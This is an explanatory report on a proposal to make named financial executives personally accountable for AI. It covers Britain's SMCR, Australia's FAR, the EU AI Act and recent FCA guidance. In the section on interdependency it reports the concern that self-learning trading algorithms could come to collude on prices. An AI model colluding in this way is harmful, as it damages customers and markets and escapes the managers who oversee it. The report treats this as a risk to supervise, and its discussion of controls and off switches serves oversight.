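# Dirk Zetzsche's proposal to hold human managers personally responsible for AI in finance

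## What is the proposal, and which accountability rules does it build on?

Dirk Zetzsche, Ross Buckley, Douglas Arner and Brian Tang have proposed that financial regulators make named executives personally responsible for the artificial intelligence (AI) that banks, insurers and investment firms use. Regulators would extend rules that several countries already have, which make a particular senior person answerable to the regulator for a particular part of a firm. To support those executives, firms would have to investigate AI systems before using them and be able to explain them, and independent committees would advise in some cases.

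Zetzsche and his co-authors call this "putting the human in the loop". They chiefly mean that a person is responsible for the AI system, whether or not that person sees its individual decisions. Elsewhere, the phrase usually means that a person checks those decisions or can stop them.

### The authors and their texts

Zetzsche is a professor of financial law at the University of Luxembourg. Buckley teaches at UNSW Sydney and Arner at the University of Hong Kong, where Tang founded a laboratory for law and technology. Buckley also chaired a digital finance advisory panel for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), though he wrote in a personal capacity. ASIC now helps run one of the regimes described below.

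Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues first set out the proposal in a February 2020 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2020). Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues published a substantially reworked version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2021), in the Sydney Law Review in March 2021. This version answered five objections instead of three. It also dealt with firms that would rather not switch off a profitable system, AI systems that collude on prices, and senior bankers who accept assurances from AI developers that they would accept from no other supplier. One claim was softened. In 2020 they wrote of "reducing" supervision from outside the firm, but in 2021 they wanted stronger control inside the firm where outside supervision was unlikely to work. Buckley, Arner and Zetzsche later included the argument in their Cambridge University Press book *FinTech*, as the chapter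 *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2023).

### The black box problem

All the versions address the "black box problem", which Buckley and colleagues define as the risk that an AI system produces undesirable results that people do not recognise or did not anticipate. They say this happens because people have difficulty understanding the system's internal workings, or because the system operates without human supervision or involvement.

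Suppose a bank trains a model on ten years of loan repayments and lets it decide small loan applications by itself. The model picks up a pattern in applicants' addresses and spending, and starts rejecting people from one ethnic group far more often than others with the same ability to repay. No one at the bank chose this. The lending staff see only a score, the developers cannot easily say which combination of inputs produced it, and the bank learns of the problem a year later from complaints. The model's opacity and the bank's failure to check its results both contributed, and either could have been enough. Even a simple model that anyone could read would do harm for a year if nobody looked at its results.

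The legal difficulty comes afterwards, when the head of lending tells the regulator that nobody could have known. Buckley and colleagues say they want to eliminate this black box argument "as a defence to responsibility and legal liability".

### Why regulators began to name individuals

Zetzsche and colleagues want to extend to AI a set of accountability rules that they trace to the 2008 financial crisis and the LIBOR and foreign exchange scandals that followed. LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate calculated from banks' daily estimates of their borrowing costs, and staff at several banks had submitted false estimates to benefit their trading positions. Britain already had a scheme for approving senior bankers, but it did not assign each of them a clear set of duties. Decisions passed through committees, and regulators found it hard to show that any one executive was at fault. The Parliamentary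 Commission on Banking Standards, which Parliament set up in 2012 after the LIBOR scandal, concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had been able to avoid blame by pointing to collective decisions and their own ignorance of what happened below them. It recommended that banks assign each key responsibility to a named person.

The result was a manager accountability regime, meaning regulation that makes named senior people answerable to the regulator for defined parts of a firm. Britain's version, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), has applied to banks since March 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019. Parliament wrote much of its detail into statute because confidence in the regulators was low after the crisis, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026).

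### How the SMCR works

For example, a firm that wants to appoint a chief risk officer first checks that the candidate is "fit and proper", meaning honest, competent and financially sound. It then applies for approval. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, shares the work of approval with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The regulators have three months by law to decide. According to HM Treasury, they already report against a two-month target, which the government proposes to make the legal limit.

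The application comes with a statement of responsibilities, a short document that lists what this person will answer for. The regulators prescribe some of the responsibilities, such as the firm's defences against money laundering and fraud, and the firm must assign each of these to someone. Banks and other large firms also keep a map showing how the responsibilities fit together. After a failure, the regulator can start from these documents instead of reconstructing who was in charge.

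The SMCR also covers staff below the senior managers whose jobs could do significant harm to the firm or its customers. The firm, rather than the regulator, must certify every year that these staff are fit and proper. They include financial advisers and the people who approve or monitor trading algorithms, so certification is one of the few parts of the SMCR that already explicitly covers automated decisions.

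Conduct rules apply to almost everyone in a firm except support staff such as caterers and cleaners. Everyone covered must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, cooperate openly with the regulators, treat customers fairly and observe proper standards of market conduct. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control and within the law, delegate only to suitable people and oversee the delegated work, and disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told.

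Finally, the duty of responsibility allows the regulator to act against a senior manager when the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area. Buckley and colleagues describe this duty as part of the conduct rules, but in law the two are separate. The duty applies only after a breach by the firm, whereas a senior manager can break a conduct rule even if the firm has done nothing wrong.

Regulators can publicly censure a manager who falls short, impose an unlimited fine, and attach conditions to the manager's approval or withdraw it. They can also ban a person from working in the industry. A senior manager of a bank also commits a criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison, if they take a decision that causes the bank to fail, were aware of the risk, and acted far below the standard that could reasonably be expected.

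### What "reasonable steps" means

Everything in the authors' proposal hangs on the test for blame, so it is worth setting out exactly. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator that relies on the duty of responsibility must establish four points:

- the person was a senior manager of the firm at the time;
- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the activities in which the breach occurred;
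- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it from continuing.

The regulator bears the burden of proof on all four. A law Parliament passed in 2013 would have put the burden on senior bankers, who would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament replaced that presumption in 2016, before it took effect.

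In its enforcement guidance, the FCA says it will compare what the manager did with what a competent manager in the same role would have done at the time, without hindsight. In the lending example, the discriminatory refusals alone would therefore not be enough to find the head of lending at fault. The FCA would have to show that the head of lending failed to do something a competent one would have done, such as testing the model for this pattern before launch or monitoring refusal rates by group afterwards.

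In a summary of *Regulating AI in Finance* for a University of Oxford law blog, Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues write that managers whose AI does not perform consistently with their responsibilities "will nonetheless be responsible". This is correct if it means that these managers must answer the regulator's questions, but too strong, at least under the SMCR, if it means that all of them can be punished. The same summary describes due diligence and explainability as the keys to a manager's "personal defence", which makes sense only if liability depends on what the manager did. We can therefore read the proposal as a plan to spell out the reasonable steps for managing an AI system, not to impose automatic liability.

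### The British reforms of 2025 and 2026

The British government is now cutting back the SMCR. In July 2025 it opened a consultation on the regime. The government, the FCA and the PRA say they want to halve its burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. Most of the 58 responses to HM Treasury favoured removing certification from the statute, and several firms called the yearly certificate a formality. A small minority said certification supports a culture of accountability below the senior managers.

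The first phase needed no new law. The regulators published their final rules on 22 April 2026, the FCA's in *PS26/6* (2026), and most of the changes took effect two days later. The law firm CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026) gives 10 July and 1 September as the dates for the rest.

A second phase depends on Parliament. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that the government introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. The Bill would remove certification and the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities from the statute, and would let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. It has passed the Lords, and UK Parliament's page on the *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) showed it before the House of Commons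 in late November.

On 22 October 2026, the FCA and PRA proposed using the new freedom to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The FCA expects firms to save £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them, after one-off costs of £61.7 million. It concedes that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent problems. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the FCA hopes to make the changes in the second half of that year. Recamara (2026), in *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*, reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, has called for faster implementation.

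The reforms matter less for the proposal than one would expect from the numbers. Senior managers whose appointment a firm only has to notify to the regulators would still be under the duty of responsibility and the senior managers' conduct rules, and firms would still have to check that their other staff are competent and suitable. The reforms would weaken the yearly certificate, which is one formal check on the people who approve and monitor a trading algorithm. The senior manager who answers for the algorithm relies on those people. Moving the statements of responsibilities into the regulators' rulebooks could help the proposal, since the regulators could then add or drop an entry for AI without going back to Parliament.

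### Australia: from the BEAR to the FAR

Australia followed Britain with the Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR), which applied the same idea on different terms. It covered large banks from July 2018 and smaller ones a year later. Each bank had to give the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) an accountability map of the whole institution and an accountability statement for every "accountable person", the Australian term for a named manager.

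In Buckley and colleagues' summary, accountable persons had to act with honesty, integrity and due skill, care and diligence; deal openly and cooperatively with APRA; and take reasonable steps to prevent anything that would damage the bank's prudential standing or reputation. Under the Australian legislation, reasonable steps include appropriate governance, control and risk management, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems.

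In 2019, a royal commission into misconduct in the industry recommended extending the regime beyond banks. Parliament did so with the Financial Accountability Regime (FAR), which replaced the BEAR for banks in March 2024 and began covering insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees in March 2025. ASIC now administers it jointly with APRA. The FAR also requires accountable persons to take reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of a list of financial laws. Only larger firms must file the statements and maps.

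The FAR turned out milder in one respect than Buckley and colleagues expected. Writing while it was still a government proposal, they said it would introduce civil penalties for accountable persons who breached their obligations. The Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023 contains no such penalty. Fines for breaches of the regime fall on the firm, and an individual risks one only for involvement in the firm's own breach, such as aiding or procuring it. An accountable person who fails to take reasonable steps can lose deferred pay, and the regulator can disqualify that person without first going to court if it is satisfied that the failure is serious enough. Disqualification can end a career, but Australia lacks the direct personal fine that exists in Britain, and the case Buckley and colleagues make relies a good deal on managers' fear of the consequences.

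### Hong Kong, Singapore and the European Union

Since 2016, Hong Kong's securities regulator has required firms to appoint a "Manager-in-Charge" for each core function, including information technology. Singapore issued guidelines in 2020 that make senior managers responsible for the functions they actually run, whatever their title and even if they work abroad. The European Union puts more weight on the board as a whole. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes a firm's management body accountable for information technology risks. Buckley and colleagues read the draft of that law as broad enough to cover AI malfunctions, although it did not specifically mention AI.

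## Why do the authors think supervising AI from outside is not enough?

Supervisors license, inspect and punish financial firms. Buckley and colleagues call this "external governance", and they call control by a firm's own board, managers and procedures "internal governance". They argue that AI leaves outsiders knowing less about what a firm does, while the usual external measures require either that knowledge or someone who fears punishment. They conclude that regulators should make managers control the AI systems, because managers work closer to them and do fear punishment.

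### What makes AI hard to supervise

Vendors often understand their AI systems far better than the banks that buy them or the supervisors that inspect those banks, a gap economists call information asymmetry. For example, a vendor of software that flags suspicious payments knows which kinds of payment it used in testing and where the software did badly. The bank sees the alerts, and the supervisor sees mainly what the bank reports. According to Buckley and colleagues, vendors have traditionally withheld full explanations for competitive reasons, and few people other than developers have the expertise to understand the systems without them.

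AI systems also depend on their data, so the same system can affect people differently. Zetzsche and colleagues give the example of software that judges borrowers by how consistently they use their phones, which could give lower scores to members of religions who put their phones away one day a week. A supervisor who tested it on customers without that habit would find nothing wrong. Old data can also mislead. Developers have trained compliance software on records from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and the authors consider those records outdated and untypical.

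The last problem is interdependency, which means that AI systems affect one another. If many funds run similar trading models, a fall in price can lead them all to sell, which lowers the price further. Algorithms that trade within milliseconds have caused "flash crashes" in this way. Buckley and colleagues are more worried that self-learning algorithms will come to cooperate on prices because this is more profitable than competing. They cite evidence that this has happened in price setting elsewhere, and think it likely in financial markets.

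Regulators share the concern. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, warned in October that AI had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse (Investment Week, *FCA chief*, 2026). In *The Mills Review*, a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, Mills (2026) adds that a fault in one widely used model could spread quickly through many firms.

Interdependency, however, is the weakest support for the authors' conclusion. A manager can examine the bank's own trading algorithm but has no right to examine a competitor's, and each algorithm may look harmless by itself. Only someone with information from many firms could see the risk they create together. Mills therefore wants supervisors to have AI tools that can find risks "no individual firm can see". Some outside controls also work without anyone understanding the algorithms. For example, an exchange can halt trading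 when a price falls too far, whatever the cause. Interdependency is therefore a reason for more outside supervision, alongside whatever managers do.

### Five outside measures

Buckley and colleagues examine five measures that a supervisor might use. The most obvious is to license AI systems before firms use them, as medicines regulators approve drugs. This would go further than the existing requirement that a new firm relying on AI explain in its business plan how the AI works, how it protects clients, how much capital backs it and what happens if it fails.

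The authors object that licensing is slow and expensive, while developers change their programs almost daily. If every change needed approval, firms would skip small improvements and, the authors expect, develop only systems with a large potential income. A self-learning system, which keeps adjusting itself while in use, would soon differ from the version the supervisor approved. Testing the system in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment with relaxed rules, would not establish how it performs outside.

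This objection is strong against a licence for a fixed piece of code, even if the system is not self-learning. Many current language models do not learn from their users while in service, but their developers keep replacing them. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models (the most capable ones) between starting work in late 2025 and reporting in July 2026. However, a regulator could approve a system together with limits on how it may change, which the authors do not consider.

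Another idea deals with AI that a firm builds itself. Rules on outsourcing already make firms monitor their crucial suppliers, but an in-house system has no supplier. The law could give the algorithm a limited legal personality, so that it could owe money in its own name, and require the firm to set aside capital for it. A lending algorithm might start with €5 million. Once compensation and fines had used up that sum, a "kill switch" would automatically stop the algorithm.

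The €5 million figure is hard to set because someone would have to know how much harm the algorithm could do. If the algorithm's limits are vague, the figure will probably be too low or too high. Buckley and colleagues say supervisors have cheaper options, such as requiring firms to report where they use AI and what losses it causes, then restricting or banning particular uses. These are also outside measures, and the authors evidently think they are workable.

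They also ask whether an AI system could hold one of the positions that regulators supervise. In some countries the law lets a company serve as an executive, or does not say whether it can, so a firm could place an AI system in a company with no other business and appoint that company. A Hong Kong venture capital fund, Deep Knowledge Ventures, announced in 2014 that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. The authors can imagine an AI director for routine tasks, such as running a company that only holds loans and passes the repayments to investors. They think the board may need a human majority to handle problems beyond the program's limits.

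Zetzsche and colleagues are firmer about compliance officers. They argued in 2020 that legislators deliberately use open terms such as "fair" and "reasonable", which nobody can reduce to yes or no. They expected an AI compliance officer to misreport widely. This reason is weaker now, because a language model can apply such words in context without a yes-or-no definition, though it can still apply them wrongly. The better reason today is that a compliance officer has to answer for the judgement, which an AI system cannot do in any sense that matters to a regulator.

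The fit-and-proper test raises a different problem. Zetzsche and colleagues ask why supervisors should review a human executive's credentials if AI makes most of the decisions. Firms also need executives who understand AI, and these people may have spent their careers in software or online retail. European authorities ask for at least three years of executive experience. If authorities required that experience to be in finance, firms might find few qualified people to hire. Zetzsche and colleagues conclude that supervisors should adapt the test, and in 2020 they called managers' qualifications one of the most important tools available. The test is therefore part of their own proposal, even though supervisors apply it from outside the firm.

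The remaining measure is punishment. Regulators usually have to prove that a firm or its staff were negligent or meant harm, which is difficult if nobody can establish how the AI system worked. Punishing the system itself would achieve nothing, because it has no salary or reputation to lose. Zetzsche and colleagues remark that a ban would deter it only if someone had programmed it with a desire to survive.

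The 2020 paper adds that executives "can do little more than select AI to the best of their abilities", so penalties may not influence them much either. The 2021 article omits this sentence, understandably, because the proposal relies on penalties influencing executives. Both versions also suggest that regulators let firms learn from AI failures without blame. The 2020 paper would keep sanctions for firms that broke rules on whether and how to make their AI explainable. This limit would fit with personal responsibility, but the 2021 article does not repeat it.

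### Outside rules for inside control

Buckley and colleagues write that external governance should work "primarily" by mandating the quality and intensity of a firm's internal governance. Regulators would still make the rules, check that firms follow them and punish those that do not. Food inspectors similarly check a restaurant's temperature records and cleaning routines because they cannot test every meal.

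The authors leave private liability law aside, so in the lending example, a regulator could ban the head of lending from the industry without any rejected applicant receiving compensation. Whether the applicants could sue the bank or the developer is a separate question, which existing law handles poorly because it is hard to prove what caused the loss.

### What supervisors and firms can test in 2026

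Part of the case against licensing was technological. Buckley and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, no software yet existed to monitor the conduct of a self-learning AI system. Taken literally, this was too broad even then. Their own 2020 paper cites a survey of 106 British financial firms, published by the Bank of England and the FCA in 2019. It found that firms using machine learning were already checking its results before and after launch, and that many had alert systems, which can flag a model that has drifted from its intended behaviour. The claim is more plausible if it means that no software let a supervisor follow a changing system and understand why it changed.

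Supervisors have since become more directly involved with AI systems. In the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, firms try nearly finished AI services in real market conditions (FCA, *AI Live Testing now open for applications*, 2026). The FCA oversees the tests with help from Advai, a London company that specialises in automated checks on AI. Seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, formed the first group in October 2025. Eight more places went to firms including Barclays, Experian and UBS, which could start testing in April 2026. The uses include investment support for consumers, detection of money laundering and payments by AI agents (FCA, 2026).

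Live testing partly meets the objection to sandboxes, because the firms work in conditions much closer to ordinary business. But it still falls far short of supervising the whole market. Firms volunteer, so a bank that doesn't want to show the regulator its lending model can stay out. The second group finishes at the end of 2026, and a good result in June is weak evidence about a model that the vendor replaces in September. The FCA will publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, nobody outside the programme can tell whether the tests found faults that the firms' own checks had missed.

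Mills recommends going further, with an "Agentic Supervisory Model" in which AI helps human supervisors detect problems across firms. The FCA's board and executives must decide whether to build it. Mills does not treat better supervision as a substitute for manager responsibility. The review found that no firm wanted to change the senior managers regime's accountability model, although many were considering how to comply with it as automation increases.

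Some financial AI is beyond the reach of both outside supervision and manager responsibility. In research for the review, about 26% of people trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, warned in October that the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice was blurring. If a tool's developer is not a regulated financial firm, the FCA has no senior manager to question under the SMCR, and only a change in the outside rules could fix that.

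### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates some financial uses of AI directly through the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed a month after the Sydney Law Review article appeared and which became law in 2024. The Act treats systems as "high-risk" if they judge whether individuals are creditworthy, or if they assess risks or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Fraud detection is exempt from the credit category. The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must manage the risks, examine the training data for bias, document the system, design it for human oversight and tell buyers what it can and cannot do.

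Lenders and insurers do not have to follow these high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The amendment also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Such systems come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so a lender could keep an old model running for years. The delay gives the authors some support, because manager accountability regimes could apply to a lending model without waiting for technical standards.

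The AI Act differs from the licensing the authors criticise, however, because providers of credit and insurance systems assess their own compliance and do not need a public body's approval first. Not every update requires a new assessment either. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider could therefore describe a credit model's monthly retraining in the first assessment and avoid repeating the assessment each month. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that providers must still monitor their systems after sale.

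This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that approval of a changing system is always out of date. It works less well for the black box problem, which includes changes that nobody foresaw.

The Act and manager responsibility mostly complement each other. The Act relies on internal governance, because a bank that uses a high-risk system can meet its duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in EU financial law. The Act also binds vendors, which manager accountability regimes do not, so a bank's executives get information they would otherwise have to bargain for. Manager responsibility covers trading algorithms, fraud detection, car insurance and loans to companies, which the Act's high-risk categories for finance leave out. Ireland will be an early test of the combination, since it is in the EU and has had its own senior executive accountability regime since July 2024.

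Managers and regulators could disagree over what counts as reasonable steps. An executive whose vendor has declared a credit model compliant may argue that relying on the declaration was enough. If regulators accept that, the Act will have given managers a new version of the excuse the authors want to abolish. The declaration covers the system as the vendor assessed it, so the bank still has to find out how the system treats its own customers.

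## What would a named manager have to do, and how much of it do regulators now require?

Buckley and colleagues would make that inquiry a legal duty. They want manager accountability regimes to include an explicit responsibility for AI, with a standard of due diligence and explainability that nobody can waive. They do not explain what waiving would involve, but they probably mean that a bank could not contract out of the standard, for instance by letting a vendor keep the workings of its model secret. These regimes would cover the people who develop, buy and deploy AI, and each firm would designate one person to answer for its technology.

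In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a British bank wants to buy a model that decides applications for personal loans of up to £15,000, and the head of lending is the named manager.

### Investigating the model

Buckley and colleagues describe AI due diligence as a full stocktaking of the system before a firm buys, adopts or deploys it. This includes mapping the data sets behind the system and assessing their quality, gaps and bias.

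For the lending model, the map might be a few pages long. The vendor trained the model on 600,000 loans that three other lenders made between 2016 and 2022. The records show which borrowers repaid, but not whether the people those lenders refused would have repaid. Very few of the borrowers had moved to Britain recently, whereas 6% of this bank's applicants have. One important input, how long an applicant has lived at their current address, comes from a data supplier the bank has never dealt with. Before the model has refused anyone, the head of lending knows where it is most likely to go wrong.

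The authors also recommend seven questions that the Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter published in 2020 for anyone buying or using an algorithm:

- Does it still work when people try it somewhere new?
- Would a simpler, more transparent and more robust method do as well?
- Could the buyer explain in general terms how it works?
- Could the buyer explain how it reached its conclusion about one person?
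- Can it recognise and signal its own uncertainty?
- Do its users treat it with the right amount of scepticism?
- Does it help in practice?

The bank can test how the model performs on new customers by running it on old applications and comparing its predictions with what the borrowers did. The question about simpler methods is awkward for the vendor because, if a scorecard that adds up points for income and past repayments predicts defaults almost as well, the head of lending will struggle to justify a model that nobody can read. The bank can't answer the questions about users and practical benefit until its staff work with the model, so an investigation that ended at the purchase would leave them unanswered.

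### Explaining the model

Explainability would require someone to be able to explain the system's functions, limits and risks for as long as the firm uses it. In 2020, Zetzsche and colleagues wanted explanations detailed enough for someone to rebuild the code. The 2021 article drops that test and makes the level of detail depend on the risk and on who needs the explanation, such as a manager, a supervisor, a court or a customer.

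The change was sensible, because an engineer could rebuild the vendor's software from a complete technical description and still be unable to tell an applicant why the model refused them a loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union made a similar point in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit assessment. It held that providing a complex formula is not enough, because the person affected is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data.

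Under Buckley and colleagues' proposal, regulators would set the limit of the sliding standard, and supervisors would check whether firms complied. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that stakeholders called it unduly burdensome for senior managers to answer for AI they do not fully understand, and that the FCA replied that it was reasonable to expect some understanding.

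### Review committees and Axon's ethics board

Buckley and colleagues write that financial regulators should create independent AI review committees with members from several disciplines. It is unclear who would appoint these committees, because their examples are committees that technology companies set up for themselves. Whoever appoints the committee, it would only advise, and the managers and the board would stay responsible.

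Later events have weakened the example that Zetzsche and his co-authors give of an effective committee. Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that persuaded it in 2019 to keep facial recognition out of its cameras. In 2022, a majority of the board advised against a police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned that June, and Axon paused the project. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with facial recognition.

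A bank's named manager would have to answer to a regulator for overriding a committee, whereas nobody at Axon had to do so for overriding the board. If a committee had warned the head of lending in writing that the model might treat recent arrivals unfairly, and he or she had launched it anyway, the warning would be strong evidence of a missed step. A committee might therefore work better under a manager accountability regime than it did at Axon, provided the regulator can read its advice.

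### The off switch

Buckley and colleagues would also require a contingency plan and, depending on the risk, an off switch. They have in mind Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft shut it down within a day, after users had taught it to produce racist messages.

A lender needs more preparation than that. If the hypothetical bank has dismissed its loan assessors, switching off the model stops its lending. The contingency plan would have to keep the old scorecard working and retain enough trained people to use it. Somebody also has to notice the fault before a switch can help.

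Firms that trade by algorithm needed an off switch before the proposal was made. Since January 2018, EU rules that Britain kept after Brexit have required them to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

### When the model fails

The hypothetical bank launches its model in March. In September, the vendor releases an update that gives more weight to time at the current address. The model then refuses 47% of recent arrivals, up from 30%, including many who would have repaid. Recent arrivals make up only 6% of applicants, so the bank's overall refusal rate rises by about one percentage point. The bank learns of the problem from complaints the following February.

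The FCA would have a good case if the head of lending had relied on the vendor's assurances, lacked a data map and watched only the overall refusal rate. The manager would argue that nobody could have known what such a complex model would do, but a competent manager would have seen from the data that recent arrivals were at risk and would have monitored their refusals separately.

A careful head of lending who checked those refusals every month would have caught the problem in October. A careful manager would miss only a more unusual failure. Suppose the address supplier breaches its contract by changing how it records people in shared houses without notice, and the model starts refusing more of them. The bank does not know which applicants live in shared houses and had no reason to ask. When complaints reveal the pattern, the head of lending switches off the model the same day and has staff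 reassess the refused applications. These applicants have suffered much the same harm as the recent arrivals did, but it is hard to name a reasonable step that the manager missed.

### Does the black box defence survive?

Buckley and colleagues want to eliminate this defence, but careful managers will keep it if regulators retain the reasonable steps test. Their definition of the black box problem includes unanticipated results, which careful managers can also face. The bank itself may still be liable for the harm. Under British equality law, for example, a lending practice can amount to indirect discrimination even if nobody intended it.

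The proposed explicit duty of explainability would still make a real difference. Today, a manager can offer the excuse that nobody could understand the model. Under the duty, saying so would come close to admitting a breach, because the manager should not have deployed a model that nobody could explain. The regulator would not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the harm.

How far this goes depends on how detailed the explanation must be. If a general account of functions, limits and risks is enough, a manager can provide one without knowing why the model refused a particular applicant. Zetzsche and his co-authors relaxed the 2020 test, which made their standard more workable but also left more room for the defence.

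Record-keeping would also help regulators. The FCA would still bear the burden of proof, but it could ask to see the data map, and a manager who had never made one would be in a weak position.

### Who answers for AI in Britain

Britain has not adopted an explicit responsibility for AI. The Bank of England and the FCA raised the idea in a joint discussion paper, *DP5/22* (2022). According to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, the FCA consulted on three options: a prescribed responsibility for AI, which firms would have to assign to a senior manager; an entry in existing managers' statements of responsibilities; and guidance on what reasonable steps mean for AI.

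The industry replied that existing governance was sufficient, and the regulators agreed, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the FCA and PRA maintained this view in their evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee.

Responsibility therefore falls on the managers who already answer for the activities in which a firm uses AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects the focus in many firms to be on the chief operations function, which normally covers technology. At the hypothetical bank, managers could argue over who is responsible, because the head of lending chose the model, the operations chief runs it, and the chief risk officer may have approved it. The statements of responsibilities ought to settle this, but the bank would have to mention AI in them only if regulators created an explicit AI responsibility.

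### What British managers must do

The PRA comes closest to the standard Zetzsche proposes. Since May 2024, it has expected banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own models to follow *SS1/23*, a statement on model risk that also covers AI. Such a bank should make a senior manager accountable for its model risk framework, keep an inventory of its models, check the data used to develop them for inappropriate bias, and have people independent of the developers validate them. These steps cover much of the AI due diligence Zetzsche proposes. *SS1/23* does not apply to smaller banks without such capital models or to most other financial firms.

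In June 2026, the FCA wrote that it would rely on existing regulations for AI, including the SMCR and the Consumer Duty, rather than introduce new ones. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA was also talking to firms about how they test models, monitor outcomes and explain decisions.

WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) describes an FCA position very close to the data map. Firms should understand where their training data came from, what its limits are and how it changes over time. Senior managers stay accountable even if the firm outsources the system. Separate operational resilience rules require banks and many other firms to plan how to keep important services running through a disruption, which covers part of the contingency plan. No general rule requires a lender to have an independent AI committee.

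*FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported in January that legal experts had called on the FCA to close gaps that could leave senior managers liable for AI failings. The same month, the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what level of assurance senior managers should have about AI that could cause harm. The Mills Review, in July, left the senior managers regime unchanged, although A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects clarification of how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

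On 19 October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, drawn from its supervision and its work with firms, in *AI in financial services* (2026). They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). A head of lending who trusted a vendor's assurances would find it hard to claim they had not been warned.

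David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects. The format lends this some support, because the examples show managers what the FCA likes and dislikes, but many real decisions fall in between. The Treasury Committee had asked about the level of assurance, and a manager who checks refusals every quarter instead of every month may still not know whether that is enough.

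The examples could still matter in enforcement, because the FCA can cite them as evidence of what a competent manager should have known. Lawyers expect the FCA to act on AI failings it has detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November. It sets out expectations for AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as payments by themselves. It is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA reminded firms that their regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. This is almost exactly the position of Zetzsche and his co-authors on who answers for AI, but the FCA restates existing duties, whereas they wanted a new one.

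### Australia, Singapore and international guidance

Australia has no separate AI responsibility either. Under the FAR, the executive in charge of a bank's information technology is an accountable person, and general duties apply to AI as they do to other systems. In *Beware the gap* (2024), ASIC reviewed 23 financial firms and found that nearly half had no policies that considered consumer fairness or bias.

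In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed more specific guidelines, under which boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, assess the risk of each use, and set controls on data, fairness, explainability and human oversight to match. The paper similarly suggests scaling explanations to risk, but Singapore would scale the whole system of controls.

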